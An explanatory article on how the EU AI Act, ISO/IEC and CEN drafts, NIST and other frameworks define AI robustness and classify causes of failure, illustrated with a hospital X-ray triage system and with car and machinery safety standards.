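# Robustness risk taxonomies for AI systems: how regulators and standards bodies classify the causes of failure

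## What robustness means in AI law and standards

An AI system is robust if it keeps performing when its inputs, its surroundings or its own parts change. Regulators and standards bodies expect developers to plan for robustness, test it and document it, and several publish lists of what can undermine it. In the European Union, Article 15 of the 2024 AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI in medical devices, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

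Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. The developer trained it on images from one make of X-ray machine, and it works well for two years. Then the hospital buys a new machine whose images have a different range of grey values. Radiologists have no trouble with them, but the system begins to miss collapsed lungs, even though nobody has attacked it and nothing in it has broken. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives an upgrade to a new X-ray machine as an example.

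The new machine is a contributor to the failure. A contributor is anything that makes a loss of performance more likely or its consequences worse. The standards use narrower terms, such as risk source, hazard and fault. Developers track contributors in a risk register, a working list that records each one's harm, rating, mitigation (a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe), test and owner.

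### Robustness and the terms next to it

The usual definition comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write AI standards through a joint committee. In a technical report on neural networks, ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The report deals mostly with changes in input data, but a note to the definition includes hardware failure and other circumstances.

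No system literally meets that definition, since none works without power. To apply it, one has to specify two things, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that has to stay steady. For a filter that keeps harmful videos from children, this is the share of allowed videos that are harmless. For a shoplifting detector, it may be the share of shoplifters caught, with some false alarms tolerated. The second is the set of changes the system has to withstand, and a risk register is largely an attempt to list them.

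Older software engineering, by contrast, emphasized invalid inputs and stressful conditions. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, quotes a 2010 definition of robustness as functioning correctly despite either. The X-rays in the example are valid files, so a conventional input check would pass every one of them.

Software engineers normally use "performance" to mean speed, so the quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 uses "functional correctness" instead, according to arc42, a reference site on software quality.

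Accuracy is how close the outputs come to the truth. Robustness is how much of that accuracy remains after a change. Researchers often measure it by subtracting accuracy on altered data from accuracy on ordinary data. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can appear more robust under one metric than under another. Suppose 5 in every 100 patients have a collapsed lung, and the system finds all five on the old machine but only one on the new, with no false alarms on either. The proportion of correct answers falls only from 100% to 96%, but the proportion of collapsed lungs found falls from 100% to 20%. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Nolte and colleagues also report that researchers still disagree about whether making a model more robust reduces its accuracy on ordinary data.

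NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Reliability is judged under those fixed conditions, so the X-ray system was still reliable on the old machine. ISO/IEC 25059 nevertheless classifies robustness as part of reliability, so a reader looking for robustness in a standard may find it under reliability.

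Resilience is used even more loosely. NIST stresses recovery, the return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A draft on systems resilience from ISO/IEC (2024) defines it as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity", which is hard to distinguish from robustness. The finished standard, ISO/IEC (2026), came out in June. The AI Act uses "resilient" to explain "robust".

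NIST describes security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use. Sources differ on whether an attack is also a robustness problem. OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* includes withstanding digital security risks in robustness. Machine-learning researchers use the term "adversarial robustness" when they test a model against inputs designed to fool it. The AI Act, however, classifies attacks under cybersecurity.

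### From fault to harm

Engineers use fault, error and failure for separate stages of one process. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside. In the hospital, the fault might be a piece of image-preparation code written for the old machine's grey scale. This fault can be harmless for years. When the first image from the new machine arrives, the code turns it into a washed-out picture (the error), the system ranks the patient as not urgent (the failure), and the patient waits six hours with a collapsed lung (the harm).

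Safeguards can interrupt the chain at any step. A check on the brightness of incoming images would catch the error before it reached the model, and a rule that a radiologist looks at every image within the hour would not prevent the failure but would prevent most of the harm. The chain also repeats at different scales, because the failure of one part is a fault in the larger system.

Learned models fit this scheme less well than ordinary code because they often have no defective line. If the preparation code had been flawless and the model had never seen the new kind of image, the fault would lie in the training data, or in the decision to keep using the system after the purchase. ISO/IEC describe deep neural networks as having built-in errors that are not simple to fix, with adversarial examples as the standard demonstration.

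The example also depends on the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained part that turns an input into a prediction. The system is the model together with everything needed to use it: sensors, databases, network connections, user interfaces, and the code that prepares inputs and processes outputs. Most research on robustness concerns models, while Article 15 applies to systems. Nolte and colleagues read the article as requiring developers to assess each component and then combine the results into a judgement on the whole system. The text on cybersecurity supports that reading because it names components one by one. However, combining separate results can miss some failures, since the X-ray machine and the model could each pass their own tests and still fail when used together. Nolte and colleagues do list interdependencies between technical solutions among the difficulties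 of evaluating a whole system.

### Intended domain and perturbation

Robustness "under any circumstances" becomes manageable once the developer has described the circumstances the system is meant for. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, uses the term "domain" for a region of the theoretically possible inputs, defined by meaningful criteria. The intended domain is the region the system is designed to handle. A perturbation is a specified change to the input or conditions, such as added noise, that testers use to check performance.

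The draft explains the rest with the example of a speech recognition system built for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that boundary, such as someone talking in the background, a poor microphone, a partly corrupted audio file, or an English technical term that has become part of German but sounds unlike most German words. The system should cope with all of these because the input is still German speech from Germany.

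Out-of-domain robustness concerns how a system behaves outside its intended domain, for example when an Austrian uses a system not designed for Austria. Users can learn what to expect in that case from tests on Austrian German, but such tests do not make the system a product for Austria.

In the draft's last, less intuitive example, a system is intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers but is used where 80% are men. Performance can change even though no single recording is unusual. If the system gets 90% of men's words right and 96% of women's (figures chosen for illustration), it scores 93% on the balanced population and 91.2% on the new one. The draft counts this as a robustness concern too, because the data's distribution differs from the one the developer planned for.

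The developer also has to decide what counts as maintaining performance. Some perturbations should not change the output at all. For example, a photograph of a car still shows a car after being rotated by five degrees. Other perturbations should change the output, but only within limits. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, where the dose has to stay inside the manufacturer's recommended range whatever the input.

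Whether a failure counts as in-domain depends on how the developer defines the domain. If the X-ray system's documentation gives its domain as "digital chest X-rays", the new machine falls inside it and the developer is responsible for the defect. If the documentation lists only two approved machine models, the same failure is out-of-domain. A developer can therefore improve its in-domain results by documenting a narrower domain, but this makes the product less useful to buyers, and European law also sets expectations for what happens outside the domain.

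### What Article 15 requires

Of the five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the first, fourth and fifth contain the duties that matter most for a risk register. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, did not change the wording of these three paragraphs, but it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

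Paragraph 1 sets the general standard that high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose, according to *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They are not strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them great weight. The Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistently". Nolte and colleagues suggest reading consistency as low variance of a metric over time, but this does not settle how low the variance must be.

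Paragraph 4 sets out the robustness duty itself. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds "unexpected situations" to the causes and gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies appear or when the system is working "outside certain predetermined boundaries". For the hospital, the system would recognise an unfamiliar kind of image and pass it to a radiologist without ranking it. Under AESIA's non-binding guide, a high-risk system should likewise detect when it is operating outside its domain.

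The rest of paragraph 4 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of biased feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. For example, if a lender's model rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender never learns whether those people would have repaid. The next round of training data then contains only applicants the model approved, which reinforces its bias. A model that no longer learns can also change the world it draws its inputs from, as when film recommendations gradually change what viewers want to watch. Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 may cover such cases, even though paragraph 4 does not mention them.

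Paragraph 5 covers attacks, meaning attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists tampering with training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", a term with no settled technical meaning.

The "appropriate" level of robustness required by paragraph 1 sounds milder than "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues treat paragraph 4 as the specific rule that fills in the general one, so that the appropriate level is the highest possible. They qualify this because other articles require providers to consider the intended purpose and the state of the art, and allow some risk to remain. They also note that a system need only be "resilient" against attacks, and suggest that the law requires more where the provider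 has more control. That explanation fits faults inside the system better than it fits the environment, which paragraph 4 also covers. The developer of the X-ray system, for example, had no say in what the hospital bought.

### The classification inside Article 15, and why anyone needs one

Article 15 does not present itself as a taxonomy, but its wording already sorts contributors in a rough way.

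| Wording in Article 15 | What separates this group | Example from the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| "within the system" | Location: inside | Preparation code that assumes the old grey scale |
| "the environment in which the system operates" | Location: outside | The new X-ray machine |
| "interaction with natural persons or other systems" | A connection between two things | The records software drops the tag that gives an image's orientation |
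| "feedback loops" | A process over time | The system retrains mostly on cases it flagged itself |
| "attempts by unauthorised third parties" | Intent | Somebody plants mislabelled images in the training data |

The groups overlap. The missed lungs had one contributing cause inside the system and another outside it, and resulted from the interaction between the two. The article also has no group for missing safeguards, because it prescribes measures instead of listing their absence as a cause. For convenience, a register can regroup the entries under three headings that the Act does not use: components, integration (the connections among components and with the outside), and mitigations that are absent or too weak.

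The distinction between accident and attack has legal consequences. The Omnibus added a provision to Article 42 under which a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The provision does not cover robustness. The draft ISO/IEC standard includes resistance to adversarial examples in in-domain robustness, so a register that follows it will list under robustness some entries that the AI Act treats as cybersecurity.

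The first reason to classify contributors is to find them. A team that writes down whatever comes to mind will list the failures it has already seen, whereas an empty heading such as "connected equipment" prompts somebody to ask the hospital what it plans to buy. The ISO/IEC draft describes searching both down from the intended domain (for a self-driving car, weather, then lighting, then road conditions) and up from failures observed in the field. Classes also help establish who has to act, because the developer can fix the grey-scale code but only the hospital can give warning of a purchase. They also help a team choose the right test. Switching a component off shows whether the backup works, comparing pairs of images from both machines shows the effect of the upgrade, and testing protection against attack requires a tester who tries to break in. These purposes conflict, because a list sorted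 by owner is awkward for planning tests, and one sorted by technical mechanism may leave an entry with no owner.

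## The general classifications and what each one sorts by

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk now exist. They sort risks by where a problem starts, when it appears, which quality of the system it damages, or what kind of harm it does. This choice determines which risks are grouped together in a register and which have no obvious place in it.

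To make the comparison easier, suppose the detector in the hospital's X-ray machine slowly loses sensitivity and nobody recalibrates it. The images get slightly flatter each month. The system still ranks every image, but it misses a growing number of collapsed lungs. There is no single date on which somebody could have looked for a change in performance, as there was when the hospital bought a new machine.

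### Causes and objectives in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 is a 2023 international standard on AI risk management, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists it as a European standard. It adopts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and adds guidance specific to AI. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), written by one of the standard's editors before it was published, explains that it contains no requirements, offers no basis for certification, and deals with risks to the organisation. Injury to a patient counts as one of the risks the organisation has to manage.

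ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the AI standard lists objectives and risk sources separately. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the US standards institute ANSI, gives eleven objectives: robustness, safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability, accountability, maintainability, environmental impact, expertise in AI, and good data for training and testing. Deussen's slides describe risks as "related to" objectives and "caused by" sources. Robustness is therefore something the organisation wants to keep, and the standard does not list it among the causes of risk.

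ISO/IEC (2023) describe seven risk sources in Annex B of the standard:

- Complexity of environment. In a simple, controlled setting, designers can prepare the system for every state it may meet. In a complex one, such as road traffic, they cannot assume that they have thought of every relevant situation, and this uncertainty is the source of risk.
- Lack of transparency and explainability. If nobody can express the main factors behind a decision in terms people understand, testers cannot tell whether the system will decide correctly in other cases. Too much disclosure can also cause trouble, by exposing private data or trade secrets.
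- Level of automation. Some systems leave an operator in full control and others run alone. Where a person has to be ready to take over, the handover can fail for lack of time or attention.
- Machine learning. This covers poor training and test data, data that stops representing the domain, and data collection so insecure that an attacker can tamper with it. It also covers continuous learning, which can change a system's behaviour in ways nobody expected at release.
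- System hardware. Examples are broken memory cells, drifting oscillators, temporary memory errors caused mostly by high-energy radiation, a trained model moved to a less capable machine, and network delays when processing happens remotely.
- System life cycle. Designers may fail to anticipate a context of use, testers may pass an update that makes the system worse, or a hospital may go on using a product that its developer no longer supports. Reuse belongs here too. ISO/IEC give the example of a system built to identify faces in photos on a social network, which somebody then uses to look for criminal suspects in surveillance footage, a task that needs far more precision.
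- Technology readiness. Immature technology carries risks that an organisation does not know about or cannot assess. Mature technology is easier to assess, but people grow complacent about it.

The seven categories differ in kind. Hardware is a part of the system, the life cycle is a span of time, and readiness mostly concerns how much experience people have. Data quality and transparency also appear among the objectives. The categories overlap, and Annex B has no rule for choosing between them. The detector, for example, belongs under hardware because a physical part has degraded, under machine learning because the images no longer resemble the training data, and under life cycle because nobody maintained the machine.

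*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes risk sources that have no harmful properties of their own but create risk through structure or organisation, such as unclear decision-making authority. Similarly, an opaque model or an immature technology raises the chance of many faults but is not itself a fault that somebody can find and replace, as a broken memory cell is. If a risk register gives "lack of explainability" its own row, that row will probably have no test and no definite harm. Lack of explainability is more useful as a reason to rate other rows higher.

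### Separating ethics from reliability

Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, built a similar list for workplace safety. They collected possible sources of risk from machine learning research and compared them with work on quality assurance and certification. They then tested the list on several fatal accidents, checking whether a risk assessment based on it would have had to address the technical defects that investigators found. It mostly would have, but some of the accidents stemmed from weak hardware, which they then added to the list.

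That check makes their list more credible, although they do not describe it in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. The list's resemblance to ISO/IEC 23894 is weaker evidence, because they also compared their sources with current work in the committee that wrote the standard.

Steimers and Schneider divide eight sources of risk into two blocks. The ethical block contains fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The reliability and robustness block contains the complexity of the task and environment, transparency and explainability, security, system hardware, and technological maturity. They don't list safety as a source because they regard it as the result of a reliable and robust system. They classify security, fairness, and privacy as causes, although ISO/IEC 23894 treats them as objectives.

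A team that copied only the reliability block into its robustness register would leave out important material on automation and control, which Steimers and Schneider place in the ethical block. There they discuss whether a system has a "critic", a second device or a person that checks its decisions, such as the radiologist who might catch a missed lung. They warn that a human critic can add risks by reacting slowly or understanding the situation poorly. Although they classify this topic as ethical, they acknowledge that high automation can threaten reliability and safety.

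They treat data more precisely than the ISO/IEC annex does. Data drift is a change in the inputs, and one of their examples is a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. For example, they describe a model that sets the minimum safe distance between a worker and a machine. If the machine starts to run faster, the sensor readings stay the same but the safe distance grows. In the hospital, concept drift would occur if doctors changed their rule for which collapsed lungs count as urgent.

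Both kinds of drift come under the complexity of the task and environment, while faults that interfere with sensor signals come under hardware. The ageing detector fits both categories because the hardware has degraded and the inputs have drifted as a result.

### From hazard to harm in prEN 18228

European standards bodies have taken a different approach in prEN 18228, a draft on AI risk management circulated for comment in May 2026. The original proposal, posted by BSI, the British standards body, was to compare standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires a risk management system, and fill the gaps. The draft differs most from those standards in whose risks it covers. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

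Germany's public comment period on the draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), and publication is planned for 30 March 2027. The draft is not yet a harmonised standard. Following the finished version will give providers a presumption of legal compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The draft defines risk as product-safety engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its classification consists of steps on the way to harm:

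1. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The detector's falling sensitivity is one.
2. A risk scenario connects the hazard to people, and is most naturally read as the course of events in between. Nobody recalibrates the detector, the model takes a flat image for a healthy lung, and the patient goes into the routine queue.
3. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A patient with a collapsed lung is now waiting among patients who can safely wait.
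4. Harm is injury, damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights. The patient's condition worsens before anyone looks at the image.

The sequence of fault, error and failure ends when the system's wrong behaviour becomes visible. The hazard chain continues to the person affected and separates exposure from injury, because some patients in the wrong queue will come to no harm. Under a note in the draft, the probability of harm therefore includes both exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm.

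Some invented figures show why the separation is useful. Suppose the drift puts ten patients with collapsed lungs into the routine queue each year and one in five of them comes to harm there, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.2 = 2 patients a year. Regular recalibration might reduce the number of misrouted patients from ten to one, which leaves 0.2 patients harmed a year. A faster routine queue would still receive all ten but might reduce the share harmed to one in twenty, which leaves 0.5. Nobody could make this comparison from a register that recorded only "detector drift, medium risk".

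The arithmetic works less well for fundamental rights. Reading a patient's file without consent interferes with the right to privacy even if the patient never finds out and loses nothing. The draft does not require a number for severity, so providers can describe such entries in words.

Annex A contains about five pages of example hazards with related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. The annex is informative, so following it is optional. It is mainly useful as a model for writing an entry. A provider who starts with a listed cause such as "poor data quality" and has to add the scenario, the exposed person and the injury will soon discover whether it creates a risk.

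According to the draft's notes to the definition of hazard, a cyber threat can be either a cause of a hazard or a hazard itself. Two teams could therefore both follow the draft and record the same attack at different steps in the chain.

### Properties, origins and kinds of risk

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The framework sorts by the properties a trustworthy system should have, such as being valid and reliable, secure and resilient, or explainable and interpretable. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable". The framework also sorts the work of risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say these functions sort by life-cycle stage, which seems wrong, since an organisation has to govern and measure at every stage. Their observation that the subcategories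 describe activities rather than risks is more convincing. The generative AI profile does list twelve areas of risk, including confabulation (false output presented as fact), but it is of little use for a system that only ranks X-rays.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 updated to version 2.0 in September 2025, sorts risks by origin. Endogenous risks arise in the technology itself, application risks in its use, and derivative risks from the wider effects of that use. How the detector's drift is classified depends on whether the X-ray machine counts as part of the system. The drift is endogenous if the developer sells the machine and the software together, but it looks more like an application risk if the hospital connects the software to a machine it already owns.

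The MIT AI Risk Repository, now in version 4 (2026), collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks and classifies each one in two ways. Its causal taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts them into seven areas of impact. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise the repository for keeping its sources' own terms. It lists dataset bias, discriminatory outcomes and a lack of diversity in development teams as parallel entries, although the lack of diversity may have contributed to the bias, and the bias may have contributed to the outcomes. The critics regard this as a trade-off for being comprehensive. A hospital that copied the entries into its register would also be listing causes alongside their possible effects without linking them.

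Eticas, an AI auditing firm, tries to avoid the problem by separating risks, mechanisms and causes. In version 3.0.0 of its taxonomy (July 2026), a risk is an abstract harm and a mechanism is a concrete way it shows up. The taxonomy doesn't list causes, such as unrepresentative data. Leakage of personal information, for example, is one risk with several mechanisms. A chatbot may repeat one user's input to another person, or it may reproduce personal data from its training set. Listing these mechanisms separately lets Eticas set a different threshold for each. It gives the worst severity score to the first at a leakage rate of 60% and to the second at 30%, because people whose data was in the training set do not know they are exposed.

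The Eticas taxonomy has 70 risks in 21 sub-groups and 10 categories. Eticas splits a risk in two if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks that auditors would always test together. The Reliability category covers wrong or inconsistent output and loss of performance "under expected conditions and perturbations". Attacks belong to a separate category, Security and Misuse. Within Reliability, the Output Integrity and Robustness sub-group covers whether the system performs correctly, and the Operational Resilience sub-group covers whether it fails safely and recovers.

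However, the scheme has had little public testing for robustness. Eticas has shown its full method, from test to grade, only for privacy and bias. It still marks Operational Resilience as emerging, and it publishes the mechanisms for only a few worked examples. A company can adopt the headings for free but has to work out most of the mechanisms itself.

Other classifications sort by life-cycle stage. A European Defence Agency annex on risk analysis lists data drift and hardware failure as separate entries under production and deployment.

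### One fault in eight classifications

The placements below are judgements, and another engineer could reasonably move several of them.

| Classification | Sorts by | Where the drifting detector goes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Cause | System hardware, machine learning or system life cycle |
| Steimers and Schneider | Cause, in an ethical and a reliability block | System hardware, or data drift under complexity |
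| prEN 18228 (draft) | Step on the way to harm | Hazard, at the start of a chain |
| NIST framework | Property of the system | Valid and reliable |
| China's framework 2.0 | Origin | Endogenous or application, depending on where the system ends |
| MIT repository, version 4 | Who, whether on purpose, and when | Unintentional, after deployment; neither "human" nor "AI" fits well |
| Eticas 3.0.0 | Kind of risk | Reliability, under Output Integrity and Robustness |
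| European Defence Agency | Life-cycle stage | Production and deployment, as data drift or hardware failure |

The drift fits several categories in the classifications that sort by cause, because several things had to go wrong. It fits only one category in those that sort by property or kind of risk, and almost everything else in a robustness register falls into that category too.

Entering one fault in several rows can make the register overstate both the risk and the protection against it. Suppose the hospital enters the drift under hardware, the unrepresentative images under machine learning and the missed recalibration under life cycle, and gives each a 2% chance of harming a patient in the coming year. Adding the rows gives 6%, but all three describe the same chain of events, so the chance is still 2%. Similarly, if each row lists the monthly calibration check as its safeguard, the register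 appears to contain three layers of protection, but all three fail if the technician forgets the check.

Putting too many causes in one category is also a mistake. The problems caused by the ageing detector and the newly bought machine both count as data drift, but a calibration schedule prevents only the first, and the new machine needs a test before it is used.

### Where components, integration and mitigations fit

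None of these classifications uses components, integration and mitigations as its headings, but one can ask where each would go.

| Classification | Components | Integration | Weak or missing mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Hardware, machine learning | Scattered: networks under hardware, handover under automation, reuse under life cycle | Only in part: poor verification under life cycle |
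| Steimers and Schneider | Hardware; data under complexity | Scattered: networks under hardware, reuse under complexity | The missing "critic", under automation and control |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Hazard | Hazard or risk scenario | Not hazards; they let a scenario continue |
| NIST properties | No heading | No heading | No heading; the four functions cover the work |
| China's framework 2.0 | Endogenous | Mostly application | No heading among the origins |
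| MIT causal taxonomy | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| Eticas 3.0.0 | Left out, as causes | Only for networks of AI agents | Operational Resilience, Governance |

Component failures are easy to place in any list of causes, but integration failures are harder to place. ISO/IEC 23894 mentions many connection problems but spreads them over several headings, so a team can work through the whole list without considering what happens between the X-ray machine and the software. Eticas has a sub-group for failures that spread from one AI agent to another, but it doesn't cover this connection because an X-ray machine is not an agent.

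Mitigations are the hardest to classify because a missing safeguard causes no harm on its own. If the detector never drifts, the lack of a brightness check on incoming images harms nobody. The chain in prEN 18228 handles this well by including the missing check in the risk scenario, as the reason a bad image reached the model. The provider then deals with it when choosing risk controls. But one missing check can appear in twenty scenarios without being recorded anywhere as a single weakness. A register can solve this by giving each shared safeguard its own entry, with no separate probability of harm, and linking that entry to every chain that relies on the safeguard.

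### What to sort a register by

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy serves every use. They argue that developers do best with life-cycle stages, policymakers with principles, researchers with comprehensive catalogues, and auditors with kinds of risk. Their firm sells audits, so they have an interest in the last of these, but sorting by kind of risk does suit an audit that covers bias, privacy and security together. It suits a register about robustness alone less well, because most entries would fall into a single one of the 21 sub-groups. Sorting by system property has the same problem, though it helps later, when somebody has to show which evidence answers which legal requirement.

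Classifying risks by life-cycle stage suits a project team because each stage has its own staff and sign-off. But a fault can enter at one stage and show at another. Eticas labels each risk with the stage where it "surfaces or is best assessed", and these can be different stages. The detector drifts while the hospital is using it, but the developer could have measured the effect before release by artificially flattening some test images. If a register lists the drift under deployment, the developer may put off that test.

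Sorting by harm groups together all the causes of the same injury. The hospital would see that detector drift, a new machine and a lost orientation tag all end with a collapsed lung in the routine queue, and that a faster queue would help with all three. But a list of harms doesn't help much in discovering causes, because a team that starts from "missed collapsed lung" can list only the causes it already knows.

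For robustness, it is therefore better to sort by cause first, because the team then knows where to look and usually who can make the repair. The headings can overlap, but the team can control this by writing one row for each route from hazard to harm, as in prEN 18228, and filing it under the earliest cause that somebody could have acted on. The other classifications become labels on the row. The detector would have one entry, under components, with labels for the stage (operation), the property (robustness) and the harm (delayed treatment). The missed recalibration and the flat images would be steps in its scenario.

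A second classification is still useful as a check. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that mapping your own categories onto other frameworks cannot reveal a missing category, because a missing category has no row in the mapping. They therefore took all twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile and looked for each one in their own taxonomy. It covered seven directly and four partially, and it lacked intellectual property. The hospital could do the same in an afternoon with the seven risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894.

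But older lists have gaps too. In their separate mapping onto 18 frameworks, Galdon Clavell and colleagues found only weak matches for risks from AI agents (systems that plan and use other software on their own) in the AI Act and NIST's framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also describes the most advanced AI systems as adding sources of risk beyond those in the standards. A developer whose system orders follow-up scans by itself would need a more recent list for the check.

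Headings also don't specify what might go wrong under them. To identify this, safety engineers have long applied guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a system. For the detector's signal, "no" means a blank image and "more" means an overexposed one, and a radiographer would probably notice either. "Less" means the slow loss of contrast, which nobody noticed.

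## Classifications used for cars, aircraft, medical devices and banks

Engineers and bank supervisors classified causes of failure long before anyone wrote general lists for AI. Their classifications are often coarser than the seven risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894, and some have only two classes, but the class determines what a firm has to do next. For example, a car engineer has to calculate a failure rate for a fault classed as a random hardware failure, but has to change how the team designs if the fault is classed as a design mistake.

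### Cars: broken parts and inadequate functions

Engineers use separate standards for car failures caused by a faulty part and failures that happen with every part working as designed. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might stop hard on a clear motorway and be hit by the car behind, either because the braking computer short-circuited or because the camera software, working as designed, took the shadow of a bridge for a stationary lorry. The driver could not tell which had happened.

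The short circuit comes under ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), which covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Random hardware failures, such as a memory cell wearing out, occur at unpredictable times but at a roughly known rate. Systematic failures have a fixed cause, usually a programming mistake. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) uses the definition from the general standard IEC 61508, under which a systematic failure can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar.

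For random failures, the firm adds up the failure rates of the parts. At the strictest safety level, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. Systematic failures have no useful rate, so the standard prescribes design, review and testing methods that become more demanding as the safety level rises.

The level depends on three ratings: severity, or how bad the injuries would be (1 to 3); exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (1 to 4); and controllability, or how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). Adding the ratings gives the same levels as the standard's table. A total of 10 is level D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. For example, a team might rate sudden motorway braking 3 for severity and 4 for exposure.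 If they rate controllability 2 because an alert driver behind can sometimes stop, the total is 9, which is level C.

For all three ratings, engineers assume that the malfunction happens and rate how bad it would be. The result determines how hard they work to prevent it. None of the ratings measures the probability of the fault, so anyone who copies one into a register that multiplies probability by severity will be missing the probability.

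The bridge shadow example falls under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers the safety of the intended functionality. An entry under this standard records a functional insufficiency and a triggering condition. The insufficiency is either a gap in the specification (nobody wrote down what the car should do about overhead structures) or a performance limit (the software cannot tell a dark patch from a dark object). The triggering condition is the circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour, in this case a low sun behind a bridge. An entry that records only "camera misclassifies objects" doesn't tell the test team what conditions to reproduce. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages because the car seems to steer well by itself.

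ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The manufacturer reduces the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting where it operates, then testing again. Reducing the unknown ones requires searching for them through long test drives, simulation and field reports, which is expensive. For example, if false braking occurs at random, a fleet has to drive about 300,000 hours without a case before the manufacturer can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below one in 100,000 hours.

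The hospital's new X-ray machine fits this second standard's concept of a triggering condition well. The ageing detector looks like the kind of hardware failure that ISO 26262 covers.

Machine learning makes the division harder to apply. If a pedestrian detector misses a man carrying a mattress, one engineer may call this a systematic fault, because the training data lacked such people and the detector will fail on the same image every time, while another may call it a performance limit. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, makes this distinction less important because it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components together. It also treats data sets much as older standards treat parts, with their own safety requirements and a life cycle from specification to maintenance. In this example, the firm would specify how many partly hidden pedestrians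 the data must contain, check that it does, and include the results in an assurance argument, which is a structured case that the evidence supports the claim of safety.

All three documents are voluntary, and ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, because this type of specification lapses after at most six years unless ISO converts it into a more permanent document. Vehicle type approval, however, is compulsory. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to demonstrate both functional and operational safety, which is nearly the same split. In the EU, the Commission must take the requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act into account when it writes vehicle rules, though the article does not apply directly to cars.

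### Functional safety in other machinery

IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 is derived, covers safety electronics in general, including those in factories and process plants. The ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety, published in January 2024, separates three uses of AI, which a factory robot arm can illustrate. AI may be part of the safety function, as when a camera system recognises people and stops the arm. AI may steer the arm while a conventional safety device, such as a light curtain, stops it whenever somebody reaches in. Or engineers may use AI to help design the light curtain. A wrong output can injure somebody directly in the first case. In the second, it can do so only if the light curtain fails to stop the arm, and in the third, only if the engineers' own checks miss the error.

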